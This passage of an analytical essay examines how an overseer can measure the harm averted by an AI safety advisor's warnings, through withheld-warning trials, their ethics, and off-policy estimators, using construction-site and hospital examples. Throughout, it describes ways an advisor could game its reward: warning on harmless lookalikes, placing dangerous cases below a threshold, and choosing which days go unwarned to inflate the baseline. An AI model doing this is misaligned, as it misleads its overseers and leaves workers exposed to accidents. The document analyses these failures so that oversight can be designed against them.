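Telling crews about the withholding could also reduce the dependence. If the advisor warns on truly dangerous days and the overseer suppresses a tenth of its warnings, then among dangerous-looking days without a warning, 10 are dangerous and 100 are not. The chance of an accident on such a day is about 0.045, compared with 0.01 if every warning gets through. A crew that knows this has a good reason to keep checking. But its checks also prevent some accidents on withheld days, so the overseer measures the value of warnings to crews that don't fully trust the absence of a warning.

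### Warnings that affect other cases

The arithmetic so far assumes that a warning about one site-day has no effect on any other. Wang and colleagues make the same assumption about hospital patients and call it *non-interference*. The assumption is often false, which can make the result too high or too low.

A crew that has received three warnings about loose planks may learn to spot them unaided, and will then have fewer accidents on days when warnings are withheld. Wilson and colleagues expected doctors to learn from the kidney alerts in this way and enlarged their trial by 20% to allow for it, although the effect of the alerts showed no sign of changing over time. Suppose learning cuts the chance of an accident on a withheld day from 0.40 to 0.30. The credit for each warning then falls from 0.25 to 0.15, even though the sites have become safer. An advisor trained on this credit would earn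 more by telling the crew to stop without explaining why, since an explanation might help them spot the next hazard without a warning.

Warnings can also take help away from others. Zhao points out that when patients share limited staff, attention given to one can delay care for another. If a warning sends the only safety inspector to one scaffold, a site whose warning the draw suppressed may lose a visit. Its chance of an accident might rise from 0.40 to 0.50, and the advisor would collect an extra 0.10 per warning for harm it had only moved from one site to another.

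Randomising larger units, such as whole sites or hospital wards, keeps most of these effects inside one group, but some still spread between groups. HealthManagement's *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* lists such contamination as a possible influence on the SCREEN results. It also lists changes in antibiotic use, which may have contributed to more gut infections.

Larger units also make each withheld warning less informative, because days at the same site resemble one another. If the overseer withholds warnings for 20 dangerous days in a row at each chosen site, and outcomes within a site have a correlation of 0.05, it needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many cases. The interval of ±0.1 then requires about 187 withheld warnings, which would lead to about 56 extra accidents.

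## When withholding a warning is permissible

When the random draw suppresses a warning, the overseer usually believes the warning is correct. For example, the overseer lets a crew work on a scaffold with a 40% chance of an accident that day so that it can set an AI system's reward more accurately, which exposes the crew to a risk that mostly benefits other people.

The argument for withholding warnings anyway is that nobody knows what an untested warning does. The kidney alerts, for instance, may have increased deaths at two hospitals. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, make a similar argument about medical risk scores. Retraining a score on patients whose doctors acted on it makes it worse for everyone, whereas withholding the score from a random group and retraining on that group harms only its members. They prove that, under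 certain assumptions, the total harm from this approach grows only as N^(2/3), where N is the population. A population eight times as large then has four times the harm, or half as much per person. They conclude that in many circumstances it is unethical not to withhold some scores.

Their proof concerns the total, so an individual patient without a score may still be worse off. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) are more cautious in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, although two of them also worked on the earlier paper. They compare two real systems. A Scottish model predicts each month who is likely to need emergency admission within a year, and family doctors may consider its score among many other factors. They think a hospital could justify withholding that score because doing so probably causes little harm. The Epic Sepsis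 Model scores hospital patients every 15 minutes, and a quick response can save a life. They argue that withholding its alerts would be a "gross violation" of research ethics even if patients consented.

A warning about a loose scaffold is much more like the sepsis alert.

### Clinical equipoise

Doctors who run trials have long had to justify giving a patient a treatment they suspect is worse. The traditional answer was that the investigator must be in *equipoise*, meaning uncertain which treatment is better. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, pointed out that almost no trial could meet this standard if it required perfectly balanced evidence. Each pair of patients adds as much evidence as any other, so the results from the first pair could already favor one treatment.

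Freedman proposed *clinical equipoise* instead. A trial may begin if competent experts disagree, or soon will, about which treatment is better, and if a successful trial could reasonably be expected to end the disagreement. An investigator may strongly prefer one treatment, as long as responsible colleagues prefer the other. Critics object that disagreement among experts doesn't reduce what a particular patient stands to lose.

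By Freedman's standard, the overseer's own confidence in a warning doesn't rule out a trial. Experts can disagree even about warnings that sound obviously useful, as they do with hospital early warning systems. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a study of Korean hospitals, cites a Cochrane review that found no consistent benefit to patients from combining such systems with rapid-response teams, but American medical societies still recommend them. A new site advisor could be in the same position if safety engineers disagreed about whether crews would respond usefully to its warnings. But if they all knew that the warnings cut the chance of an accident from 0.40 to 0.10, there would be no disagreement to justify a trial.

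### Consent and the duty to warn

The overseer could ask for consent before withholding warnings. Chislett and colleagues warn that if only volunteers go without a score, the model will be retrained on patients who differ from the rest, and will be less accurate for everyone else. The overseer can avoid part of this problem by asking all the crews in advance and then randomising among those that agree. The comparison is then fair for those crews, though its result may not apply to crews that refused.

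Unlike a patient with sepsis, a builder can consider calmly whether to consent before the work starts. But a builder may be afraid to refuse an employer, and one worker's consent doesn't cover the others on the scaffold. Freedman argues that consent isn't enough when the doctor knows a treatment is inferior, because the doctor shouldn't offer it at all.

Research rules allow many experiments without consent. Meyer, Heck and colleagues note in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019) that US regulations often don't apply to hospital "quality improvement" projects, and that some trials with minimal risk don't need consent. According to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, social media users rarely know when they are in an experiment. The overview recommends consent, or an explanation afterwards,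 when a test might be deceptive. Withholding a warning from a crew that assumes silence means safety might deceive them, and the risk to them isn't minimal.

Meyer argues in slides on the same research (2019) that organisations with captive audiences, such as health systems and businesses, often have an ethical obligation to test their policies. That is a good reason to run experiments, but captive audiences also find it hardest to refuse to take part.

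The law may be stricter than research ethics. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten, which can mean warning them. Both rules depend partly on what the responsible person knew or should have known. If the overseer is also the employer, its log of suppressed warnings could show that it knew about the hazard and withheld the warnings.

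Freedman notes that malpractice actions compare a doctor's conduct with what other doctors do. By that standard, an overseer's legal risk would be lowest while few sites use such warnings and would rise once most do. It is hard to predict how a court would treat a random draw, so an overseer would need legal advice before starting one.

### What people object to

Even a lawful experiment can cause an outcry. Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants to see whether people object to experiments that compare two acceptable policies. In one study, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to remind doctors of safety precautions, and rated the director's decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5. Printing the precautions on doctors' badges averaged 3.93 and putting up posters averaged 4.35, but randomly assigning patients to one or the other averaged 2.74. In the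 four experiments where the researchers coded comments, 18% of people who read about an experiment complained about missing consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read that the director imposed one policy on everybody.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, gave a simpler explanation. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. Then 60% will object to an experiment that serves one or the other at random, even if nobody minds experiments. They reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios by estimating how each person would rate whichever policy they liked less. These estimates averaged 3.44, and ratings of the experiments averaged 3.48. They added that in the hospital scenario, only the director who ran the experiment knew of two life-saving measures and failed to use both.

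Heck, Chabris and colleagues tested this in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020) by showing 1,955 people both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, participants on average rated the experiment below whichever policy they liked less. Across all five, 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy. Still, 37% ranked the experiment as the best option.

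Mazar and colleagues later tried to replicate the effect and concluded that it was neither general nor robust. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that Mazar's team had reproduced the original result when it repeated the original study, and that it had changed the scenarios in several ways in its other tests.

This dispute matters mainly for low-stakes warnings. If Dietvorst and colleagues are right, an overseer can avoid most objections by withholding only warnings that people wouldn't miss, but if Heck and colleagues are right, some people will object even then. Both sides should expect an outcry if an overseer withholds warnings on dangerous days, because few people would accept leaving a crew on a scaffold that the system predicts is unsafe. The participants were in no danger, so real crews might object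 more strongly.

### A trial with no end

A medical trial ends when researchers have answered its question, but an advisor in continual training needs new comparisons for as long as training lasts. Suppose that, at a withholding rate of 0.1, two years of data on the dangerous days give the correct estimate of 0.30 for the averted harm. The 95% interval would run from about 0.08 to 0.52, entirely above the 0.05 cost of a response, so reasonable engineers would probably agree that the warnings are worthwhile. Equipoise would then end about eight years before the overseer had measured the averted harm to within ±0.1.

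Chislett and colleagues make the same point about risk scores. Once a hospital has shown that a score helps, there is no equipoise, and there is no reason to use a score that doesn't help. They defend continued withholding as maintenance, since a score becomes less accurate as patients and treatments change. An overseer could make the same argument about its baseline. But withholding on these grounds doesn't meet Freedman's second condition, because no result would ever end it.

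The overseer could instead run a new trial whenever a real doubt arises, for example after a major retraining or a change in how crews respond. Between trials it would have to reuse the old baseline, and the advisor could exploit that by switching to harmless lookalikes. The overseer could prevent this by rewarding only warnings sent during trials, provided the advisor couldn't tell when a trial was under way. The advisor would then have the same incentives all year, but it would learn from far fewer warnings.

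### Cheaper ways to compare

An overseer can reduce the cost of withholding in several ways, but each measures less than a full random draw.

Before launch, the advisor can run silently, writing its warnings to a log that nobody reads until later. No crew loses a warning it already had. If the advisor flags the 100 dangerous days, about 40 accidents will happen on those days, which gives the correct baseline. Zhao places silent trials before limited use and controlled trials. Silent trials don't measure how crews respond to warnings, and the baseline becomes outdated if the advisor later flags different days.

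Leaving the log unread is also uncomfortable. Freedman objects to a similar arrangement, in which doctors leave a trial's interim results to a monitoring committee. He argues that doctors have a duty to find out what matters for treatment, and he compares the arrangement to failing to call the laboratory for a patient's test results.

**Staggered roll-out.** *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes an alert system that the US health system Kaiser Permanente introduced in stages at 19 Californian hospitals between August 2016 and January 2019. The model flagged patients with at least an 8% risk of deteriorating within 12 hours, and nurses working remotely reviewed each alert before contacting the ward. For hospitals that didn't have the system yet, the researchers worked out afterwards from patient records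 when it would have sent an alert, so there were no unread warnings while those patients were being treated.

The researchers compared 15,487 hospital stays with alerts and 28,462 that would have triggered one. Within 30 days, 15.8% of patients with alerts died, compared with 20.4% of those without. After adjustment for illness and trends over time, the relative risk was 0.84 (95% interval 0.78 to 0.90), and the researchers estimated that the system avoided 520 deaths a year. Deaths didn't rise among patients who triggered no alert, so there was no sign that alerts took care away from them.

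Some hospitals had to wait anyway because there were too few teams to install the system everywhere at once. But the researchers chose the order at random for only the first three hospitals, and practical convenience determined the rest. They found no consistent change in care that would explain the lower death rate, and couldn't rule out a general change in hospital culture. They also lacked the technical means and the approval to randomise individual patients. An overseer can make this comparison only until the last site gets the advisor. It also measures the effect of the whole programme, including the nurses, and can't be used to credit any single warning.

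The overseer could hold back a random share of warnings for two hours instead of all day. Suppose accidents on a dangerous day are equally likely at any point in an eight-hour shift. The chance of an accident during the delay is then 0.10 without a warning and 0.025 with one, so each delay adds 0.075 expected accidents, a quarter of what suppressing the warning all day adds. But because accidents within two hours are rarer, the overseer would need about six times as many delays to measure the effect with the same relative precision. Delays would therefore cause about one and a half times as many extra accidents in total, though with less added risk on each occasion. They also wouldn't measure what would have happened without a warning in the other six hours. For sepsis alerts, where doctors may act within 15 minutes, even a short delay could be dangerous.

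The crew could always get the warning, while a random draw decides whether an inspector gets it too. If the inspector's visit lowers the chance of an accident from 0.10 to 0.08, the trial measures that 0.02 reduction but not the 0.30 reduction from warning the crew. The inspector's effect would also be a bad basis for the reward, because the advisor could increase it by giving the crew a vague warning, which would leave more danger for the inspector to remove.

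An independent committee can end the withholding once the evidence is clear, which limits the harm but biases the result. Suppose the overseer stops after one year if the 95% interval for the difference in accident rates between withheld and delivered warnings excludes zero. If accidents follow 10% of delivered warnings, as expected, the overseer stops only when at least 5 of the 10 withheld days have accidents, which has about a 37% chance of happening. It would then estimate the baseline at 0.50 or more, when the correct figure is 0.40. If it keeps using that estimate, the advisor's reward for every later warning on a dangerous day will be at least 0.10 too high.

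### Where a warning barely pays for itself

The overseer could also withhold warnings only where they do about as much good as responding to them does harm. Suppose some sites have borderline days on which the chance of an accident is 0.12 without a warning and 0.07 with one. The warning averts 0.05 of an accident on average, and responding to it is as bad as 0.05 of an accident, so withholding it does no net harm.

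This makes randomisation much easier to defend, but people still get hurt. To measure the averted harm to within ±0.05, the overseer would have to withhold about 262 warnings and deliver as many. Withholding them would lead to about 13 extra accidents and avoid interrupting work on 262 days. Workers would suffer the injuries, and the employer would gain much of the working time saved.

The overseer also learns little from this result about dangerous days, when the chance of an accident without a warning is 0.40. On borderline days, the chance of an accident without a warning is 12/7 of the chance with one. If the overseer applies that ratio to the 0.10 it observes after warnings on dangerous days, it gets a baseline of 0.17, and a useful warning earns a reward of 0.02 instead of 0.25. The overseer would also need past records to check whether any such extrapolation can work.

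The information gap between the overseer and the advisor can also make the overseer misjudge which days are borderline. Suppose one in six days in some group is dangerous and the others are harmless lookalikes. A warning on a day chosen at random from this group averts 0.05 on average, so the overseer may classify the whole group as borderline. But a good advisor warns only on the dangerous days, so its decision to warn is evidence that the day isn't borderline. Withholding one of those warnings increases harm by 0.25.

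A fixed alert threshold allows a similar comparison without a random draw. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, a study at Stanford Hospital, staff received an alert when a patient's risk score reached 65 out of 100. Patients just below 65 should closely resemble those just above it, so a researcher can compare the two groups. Again, a researcher learns little this way about patients who score 90. If the advisor calculates the score itself, it can also inflate the baseline by placing dangerous cases just below the threshold and harmless ones just above.

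### Disasters and one-off events

For the worst harms, randomly withholding warnings is indefensible and nearly useless. Suppose an explosion would be as bad as 1,000 ordinary accidents, and a warning reduces its chance from 0.01 to 0.001. Withholding one warning then adds expected harm equal to 9 accidents. If the overseer withheld 10 warnings, the added expected harm would equal 90 accidents, and there would still be about a 90% chance that no explosion occurred and the overseer learned almost nothing.

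With a one-off event, such as the first filling of a particular dam, the overseer has no group of similar cases to compare. It could still decide at random whether to withhold the warning, but it would see only one outcome and couldn't tell how much of it was due to that decision. It could instead randomise warnings about small leaks or other minor faults, but the effects of those warnings might be quite different from the effect of warning about a failing dam.

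An overseer should therefore exempt warnings of catastrophe from the draw, but this exemption gives the advisor a reason to make ordinary hazards sound catastrophic. The overseer can limit this by using facts the advisor doesn't control, such as how much fuel is stored on a site, to decide which warnings are exempt. The overseer still needs a baseline for the exempt warnings and has to get it without withholding any.

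## Estimating the unwarned outcome from past records

Past records usually include many days without a warning, and the overseer can study them without exposing another crew to danger. But somebody chose which days got no warning, so those days may not resemble the ones the advisor warns about now.

*Off-policy evaluation* means using cases handled under one rule to estimate what would have happened under another. A researcher might use records of how doctors dosed a drug to estimate how the patients would have done under a computer's dosing rule. The overseer needs to evaluate the rule "never warn", because the harm under that rule is the counterfactual baseline.

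Suppose that in the year before the advisor arrived, a supervisor monitored the 1,000 site-days using the overseer's instruments. Of the 200 days that looked dangerous, the supervisor warned on 160 and missed 40 because of other work. That work was unrelated to the danger, so half of the missed days were truly dangerous, as among all 200, and the other half only looked dangerous. The expected total was 8.2 accidents across the 40 missed days and 8 across the 800 ordinary-looking days, when the supervisor never warned.

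Dividing those 16.2 accidents by the 840 unwarned days gives 0.019 accidents a day. The correct rate if the supervisor never warned is 0.049, or 49 accidents a year. The simple average is too low because the supervisor warned on most of the dangerous-looking days, so the unwarned group excludes them.

### Three ways to correct the average

*Importance weighting* counts the missed days more heavily. Let x be what the instruments show and e(x) the share of such days on which the supervisor warned. The estimate is

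(1/n) Σ (1 − W) · Y / (1 − e(x)).

This is the weighting used with random withholding, except that the overseer has to estimate the probabilities instead of setting them. Each missed dangerous-looking day stands for 1/0.20 = 5 such days, so the 8.2 accidents on the missed days count as 41. Adding the 8 accidents from ordinary days gives 49. To evaluate a different rule, the overseer would weight each day by the probability of the supervisor's action under that rule, divided by the probability that the supervisor would take that action.

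An *outcome-model estimator* instead learns to predict the harm m(x) on an unwarned day of each kind, then averages the predictions over all the days, including those with warnings:

(1/n) Σ m(x).

If the model learns the correct accident rates, 0.205 for dangerous-looking days and 0.01 for the others, it predicts 200 × 0.205 + 800 × 0.01 = 49 accidents. If it learns 0.15 for dangerous-looking days, perhaps because the model is too simple, it predicts 38.

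The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the weights only to correct its errors:

(1/n) Σ [ m(x) + (1 − W) · (Y − m(x)) / (1 − e(x)) ].

With the faulty model, the 40 missed days had 8.2 accidents when the model predicted 6. Counting the difference of 2.2 five times adds 11 to the 38, which gives 49 again. The estimator gets its name because it is right on average if either the model or the weights are right. Suppose the overseer wrongly believes that the supervisor warned on 90% of dangerous-looking days, and so counts each missed day ten times:

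| Estimated accidents in a year without warnings | Correct weights | Wrong weights |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 49 | 90 |
| Outcome model, correct | 49 | 49 |
| Outcome model, faulty | 38 | 38 |
| Doubly robust, correct model | 49 | 49 |
| Doubly robust, faulty model | 49 | 60 |

### When there is little to compare with

All three estimators need *overlap*, meaning that people sometimes warned and sometimes didn't on days of the same kind. If the supervisor had warned on every dangerous-looking day, there would be no missed days to weight, and importance weighting would count only the 8 accidents on ordinary days. An outcome model would still produce a number for dangerous-looking days, but it would be extrapolating from ordinary ones. It might predict 0.01, and a useful warning would then lose 0.14, or it might predict 0.60 by extending a steep curve. Nobody could tell from the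 records which prediction was closer to the truth, and the doubly robust estimator would have no errors to correct.

A few exceptions to the rule don't help much. If the supervisor had warned on 99% of dangerous-looking days, only two would have gone unwarned, each standing for 100. The estimated baseline for the group could then only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and it would be 0 nearly two times in three. Researchers summarise this problem with the *effective sample size*, which *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives as

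(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

where w is the weight on each case. When the supervisor warns on 80% of dangerous-looking days, the year's 840 unwarned days are worth about 556 equally weighted ones. At 99%, the 802 unwarned days are worth about 48.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases makes the estimate less variable but adds some bias, and so does capping the weights. But if the overseer capped them at 20 in the 99% case, the two missed days would stand for 40 days instead of 200, and the baseline would average 0.041 instead of 0.205.

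The weights grow much faster when a case involves several decisions, because the weights for each decision are multiplied together. If a fault lasted five days and the supervisor independently had a 0.80 probability of warning each day, the chance of no warning on any of the five days would be 0.20⁵, or 0.00032. With 20 such faults a year, the overseer would wait about 156 years on average for one unwarned example.

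Medical researchers ran into this problem when they began training AI systems to recommend treatments from hospital records. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) examined sepsis patients whose doctors adjusted fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received every treatment that the system would have chosen. Those patients had also spent much less time in intensive care, about 15 hours compared with an average of about 52. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

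The outcome model's estimates, by contrast, varied little but were far too high. It scored the learned policy at about 70 on a scale where 50 already meant that nobody died.

An overseer could find more matches by defining "similar days" more loosely, but the result then depends on the definition. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' conditions into 100 groups and trained a policy on them. When they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

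The difficulty persists with newer AI systems. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, evaluated a language model's sepsis recommendations on 500 patients and report an effective sample size of 1.9. They had already limited extreme weights, which affected 47% of the individual steps. The 1.9 doesn't apply to their main estimate, which comes from an outcome model, but it shows how few patients had been treated as the language model recommended.

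Overlap can also fail outside medicine. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses stored answers to estimate how well a language model would do if it wrote N answers to each question and a scorer picked the best. The effective sample falls from 3,973 questions at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256, because a selective rule tends to pick answers that are rare in the records. Similarly, a good advisor tends to warn on days when a sensible supervisor would nearly always have warned, so the records contain few similar days without a warning.

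The problem is milder when the new rule stays close to the old one and each decision can be judged separately. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluated single turns of conversation and made no claims about long-term effects. It capped the weights at 50, and the cap affected at most 0.29% of them.

A large effective sample doesn't prove that an estimate is good either. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) reports simulations in which overlap steadily worsened. The effective sample fell from 828 to 134 with well-calibrated weights, but only from 899 to 644 with misspecified weights. The misspecified weights kept a larger effective sample because they weren't correcting enough.

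Grouping records into blocks of time can introduce further errors. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of treatment policies learned from records and found that 45 had evaluated the policies only on historical data. It then tested the common shortcut of grouping events into blocks of a few hours. In real intensive-care records, this reversed the apparent order of more than 70% of the glucose readings and insulin changes that fell in the same block. In a trial on 30 virtual patients, evaluation on grouped records predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. A log with one line per site per day has the same weakness. If an accident at nine prompted a warning at ten, the accident would appear to have followed the warning and would be missing from the baseline.

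### Reasons nobody wrote down

So far, the supervisor has missed days by chance. Suppose instead that the supervisor walks around the sites and can partly tell the dangerous days from the lookalikes, warning on 90 of the 100 dangerous days and 70 of the 100 lookalikes. There are still 160 warnings and 40 missed days, but now only 10 of the missed days are dangerous. The 40 missed days have 4.3 accidents in total on average, so the estimated baseline is 4.3/40, or about 0.11, instead of the correct 0.205.

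At 0.11, the advisor loses about 0.04 for a useful warning and gains about 0.05 for a useless one, so it would warn on all the lookalikes and none of the dangerous days.

*Confounding* occurs when the records omit something that affected both the decision to warn and the outcome. All three estimators then give the same wrong answer, so Zhao warns against treating their agreement as a reason to ignore the assumptions they share. More data wouldn't help, and no one can test for confounding from the records alone, because the outcomes that would reveal it never happened.

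Gottesman and colleagues found that, by one of their estimators, the best policy for sepsis was never to give fluids or blood-pressure drugs. The patients whom doctors had left untreated did well because they were at lower risk to begin with.

The error can persist even when researchers take it seriously. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, describe how doctors came to prescribe hormone therapy after menopause to prevent heart disease. A large observational study found 40 to 50% less heart disease among women who took it. In the parallel randomised trial, so many of the women on hormones developed heart disease that the researchers stopped that part of the trial early.

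Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, shows a less obvious way such estimates can go wrong. Rhee trained a system to choose anti-clotting drugs using records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients. A standard evaluation using an outcome model suggested that the system improved on the doctors' choices by 0.0101, a small but highly statistically significant amount (p = 0.0002). But a patient's condition after three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. When Rhee removed the part of each outcome that was predictable before treatment, the improvement fell to 0.0025 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The adjustment could also have removed up to 27% of a real benefit, but that is too little to explain the fall. Importance weighting couldn't determine whether the improvement was real, because the effective sample was only about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the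 total.

### Bounds on hidden confounding

An overseer who can't rule out confounding can at least ask how much damage a given amount could do. Kallus and Zhou do this by limiting how far the unrecorded reasons u could have shifted the odds of treatment. In the version that Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use, the limit is

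1/Γ ≤ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ÷ [e(x,u) / (1 − e(x,u))] ≤ Γ,

where e(x,u) is the chance of treatment given everything that influenced the decision. Γ = 1 means that nothing important is missing from the records.

For the supervisor who walks around the sites, the odds of a warning on a dangerous-looking day are 0.80 to 0.20, or 4. On truly dangerous days they are 9, so Γ has to be at least 9/4 = 2.25. Each missed day could then stand for between 1 + 4/2.25 = 2.8 and 1 + 4 × 2.25 = 10 days, instead of five. The baseline would be 0.06 if the 4.3 accidents fell on days with the lowest possible weight, and 0.215 if they fell on days with the highest. The correct figure, 0.205, is just below the top of this range.

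This calculation requires the weights to add up to the 200 dangerous-looking days. A looser one, which lets every weight vary freely and rescales them afterwards, gives a range from 0.03 to 0.30. Bounds that are too wide lead to overly cautious policies. Hess and colleagues derive *sharp* bounds, the narrowest that the assumption allows, and note that Kallus and Zhou's are not sharp.

Kallus and Zhou use their bounds to choose the policy with the best worst-case improvement over an existing one, such as treating nobody. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) writes the same kind of goal as a formula. With harm in place of welfare, it is to maximise

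min E[ Y(0) − Y(π) ],

where Y(π) is the harm under policy π and the minimum covers every pattern of confounding that the limit allows. In a case study based on the hormone data, Kallus and Zhou found that ordinary methods learned harmful policies while theirs could still improve on the existing one.

Rewarding the advisor in the same way, by crediting it with the lowest baseline in the range, limits excess reward. But it can remove the reward for useful warnings before it removes the reward for useless ones. For example, the first supervisor missed days only because of other work. The overseer can't know that this was the reason, so it allows for Γ = 1.5, which lowers the baseline from 0.205 to 0.15. At that baseline, a warning on a truly dangerous day earns nothing, while a warning on a lookalike still earns 0.09.

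Wang and colleagues make the general point that robust estimation isn't enough when the agent can act on information the regulator lacks. Kallus and Zhou's method chooses a policy that depends only on what is in the records, but the advisor chooses its own policy and can tell which days are harmless.

With the second supervisor's records, the low end of 0.06 makes every warning worthless, so the advisor stays silent. The high end of 0.215 has almost the same effect as the correct 0.205. The sites gain 20 if the advisor can warn without limit, but lose 5 if it is limited to 100 warnings. The low end, which is the cautious choice, is therefore sensible when warnings are scarce or expensive, but not when missed dangers matter more.

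The overseer also has to choose Γ from knowledge of how people made the decisions, because it can't be estimated from the records. An advisor that helps with that analysis could raise its own baseline by arguing that the records are complete.

Γ also covers only one kind of error. Stroke severity was in the records, but it distorted Rhee's result through the outcome that the system was rewarded for. The inflated result still passed a related check, the *E-value*, with a very high score of 18.37. The E-value measures only how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to explain an effect away.

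### Days just above and below the limit

A fixed warning rule destroys overlap almost everywhere, but it still allows a comparison of cases just above and just below the limit, which economists call a *regression discontinuity*. Suppose the instruments give each day a danger score from 0 to 100 and an old rule triggered a warning at 60. The averted harm at the limit is

(average harm as scores approach 60 from below) − (average harm as they approach 60 from above).

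Suppose 60 days fall just below the limit and 60 just above it, and each group has 10 dangerous days and 50 lookalikes. The group below the limit averages 4.5 accidents in total, or 0.075 per day, and the group above averages 1.5, or 0.025 per day. The difference of 0.05 is the correct averted harm per warning for this mixture of days. Unlike withholding warnings at random, this comparison causes no extra accidents, because the old rule had already left the days below the limit unwarned.

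Measuring the difference to within 0.05 takes about 144 days on each side. To get that many, the overseer may have to compare days scored 50 to 59 with days scored 60 to 69. The higher-scored days are more dangerous, which makes the warnings look less effective than they are. Researchers usually deal with this by fitting a line to the outcomes on each side and comparing the two lines at 60.

If the overseer used the baseline of 0.075 for days with much higher scores, a warning on a truly dangerous day would lose 0.075.

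Suppose the advisor calculates the score and puts all 20 dangerous days just below the limit along with 40 lookalikes, leaving 60 lookalikes just above. The baseline rises to 0.14 and each useless warning earns 0.08. The sites have 3 more accidents, because 10 dangerous days that used to get a warning no longer do. Researchers often check for tampering by looking for a pile-up of cases on one side of a limit, but here there are still 60 days on each side, and the overseer's instruments can't distinguish the dangerous days from the lookalikes.

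### Who decided which days went unwarned

A previous supervisor's records may be confounded, but rewarding an advisor doesn't change the choices that supervisor made. If the records are the advisor's own, the reward could influence when it warns, because the reward is calculated from the days it leaves unwarned.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues give sufficient conditions for using each kind of record. With records from elsewhere, the following must hold:

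- Among cases of the same kind, the decision to treat had nothing to do with how the case would turn out.
- Some cases of every kind went untreated, and treating one case didn't affect another.
- The untreated outcome depends on the recorded facts in the same way then as now.
- The records cover every kind of case that now arises.

The regulator only needs the untreated outcomes, so the old treatment doesn't have to resemble the new one. Records from sites where nobody ever issued a warning would work very well.

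When the estimate comes from the agent's own untreated cases, Wang and colleagues require that the agent base its decisions only on what the regulator can see, and that some cases of every kind go untreated and be recorded. An advisor that knows more than its overseer breaks the first requirement, and the reward doesn't make it meet the second. The overseer could require the advisor to leave some days of every kind without a warning, but Wang and colleagues note that such a restriction may be impossible or unethical.

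Wang and colleagues also prove that an estimate from the agent's untreated cases always lies between the true values for the best and worst cases of that kind. For dangerous-looking days, that means anywhere from 0.01 to 0.40. The advisor picks the point, and it needs very few days to do so. Suppose it warns on 195 of the 200 dangerous-looking days, and the overseer sets the baseline from the other five:

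| The five days left unwarned | Expected baseline b | Advisor's reward | Net benefit to the sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lookalikes | 0.01 | −18.75 | 20.25 |
| Chosen at random | 0.205 | 19.50 | 19.50 |
| All truly dangerous | 0.40 | 57.75 | 18.75 |

The benefit to the sites hardly changes from row to row. But by leaving the five worst days unwarned instead of the five safest, the advisor raises its reward by 76.5, and the sites have 1.5 more accidents. When it chooses the five unwarned days at random, its reward equals the real benefit.

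Sensitivity bounds can't fix this. They assume a limit, Γ, on how much hidden information affects treatment, and Wang and colleagues point out that this assumption is less reasonable when the agent chooses the treatments while producing the data. In the last row, the advisor warns on every lookalike, so the odds of a warning on those days are infinite and no finite Γ is large enough.

An advisor can spoil its own records without planning to. Suppose it thinks only about the current year, and the overseer starts with a baseline of 0.205 from the old supervisor's records. Both kinds of warning earn a reward, so the advisor warns on all 200 dangerous-looking days, and the overseer has no unwarned ones to learn from in the second year. If a cap limits the advisor to 100 warnings, it uses them on the lookalikes, and the second year's baseline rises to 0.40.

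Wang and colleagues suggest that a regulator might combine outside records with the agent's untreated cases. This slows the inflation of the baseline but doesn't stop it. If the advisor adds five dangerous days a year to the first supervisor's 40 missed days, the baseline rises from 0.205 to 0.227 after one year and 0.313 after ten. Records from an earlier version of the advisor are no safer if the overseer trained that version on the same reward.

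Even human records can be trusted only if the people who made them had nothing to gain from the baseline. The refrigerant factories that raised output in their baseline years knew how those years would be used. An overseer should therefore collect the records before announcing the scheme, and set the rule for choosing comparison cases without consulting the advisor.

### Records that go out of date

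Records from before the advisor was introduced have a great advantage, because the advisor couldn't have influenced them, but they describe the sites as they used to be. Zhao notes that changes in practice can be mistaken for effects of treatment, and that deploying a system changes the process that produces the data.

Suppose the sites buy better scaffolding, which halves the chance of an accident on dangerous days to 0.20 without a warning and 0.05 with one. The correct baseline for dangerous-looking days falls to 0.105, but the old records still give 0.205. An advisor that warns on all 200 of these days earns 25, although the net benefit of its warnings is only 5, because the other 20 is for accidents that the scaffolding prevented.

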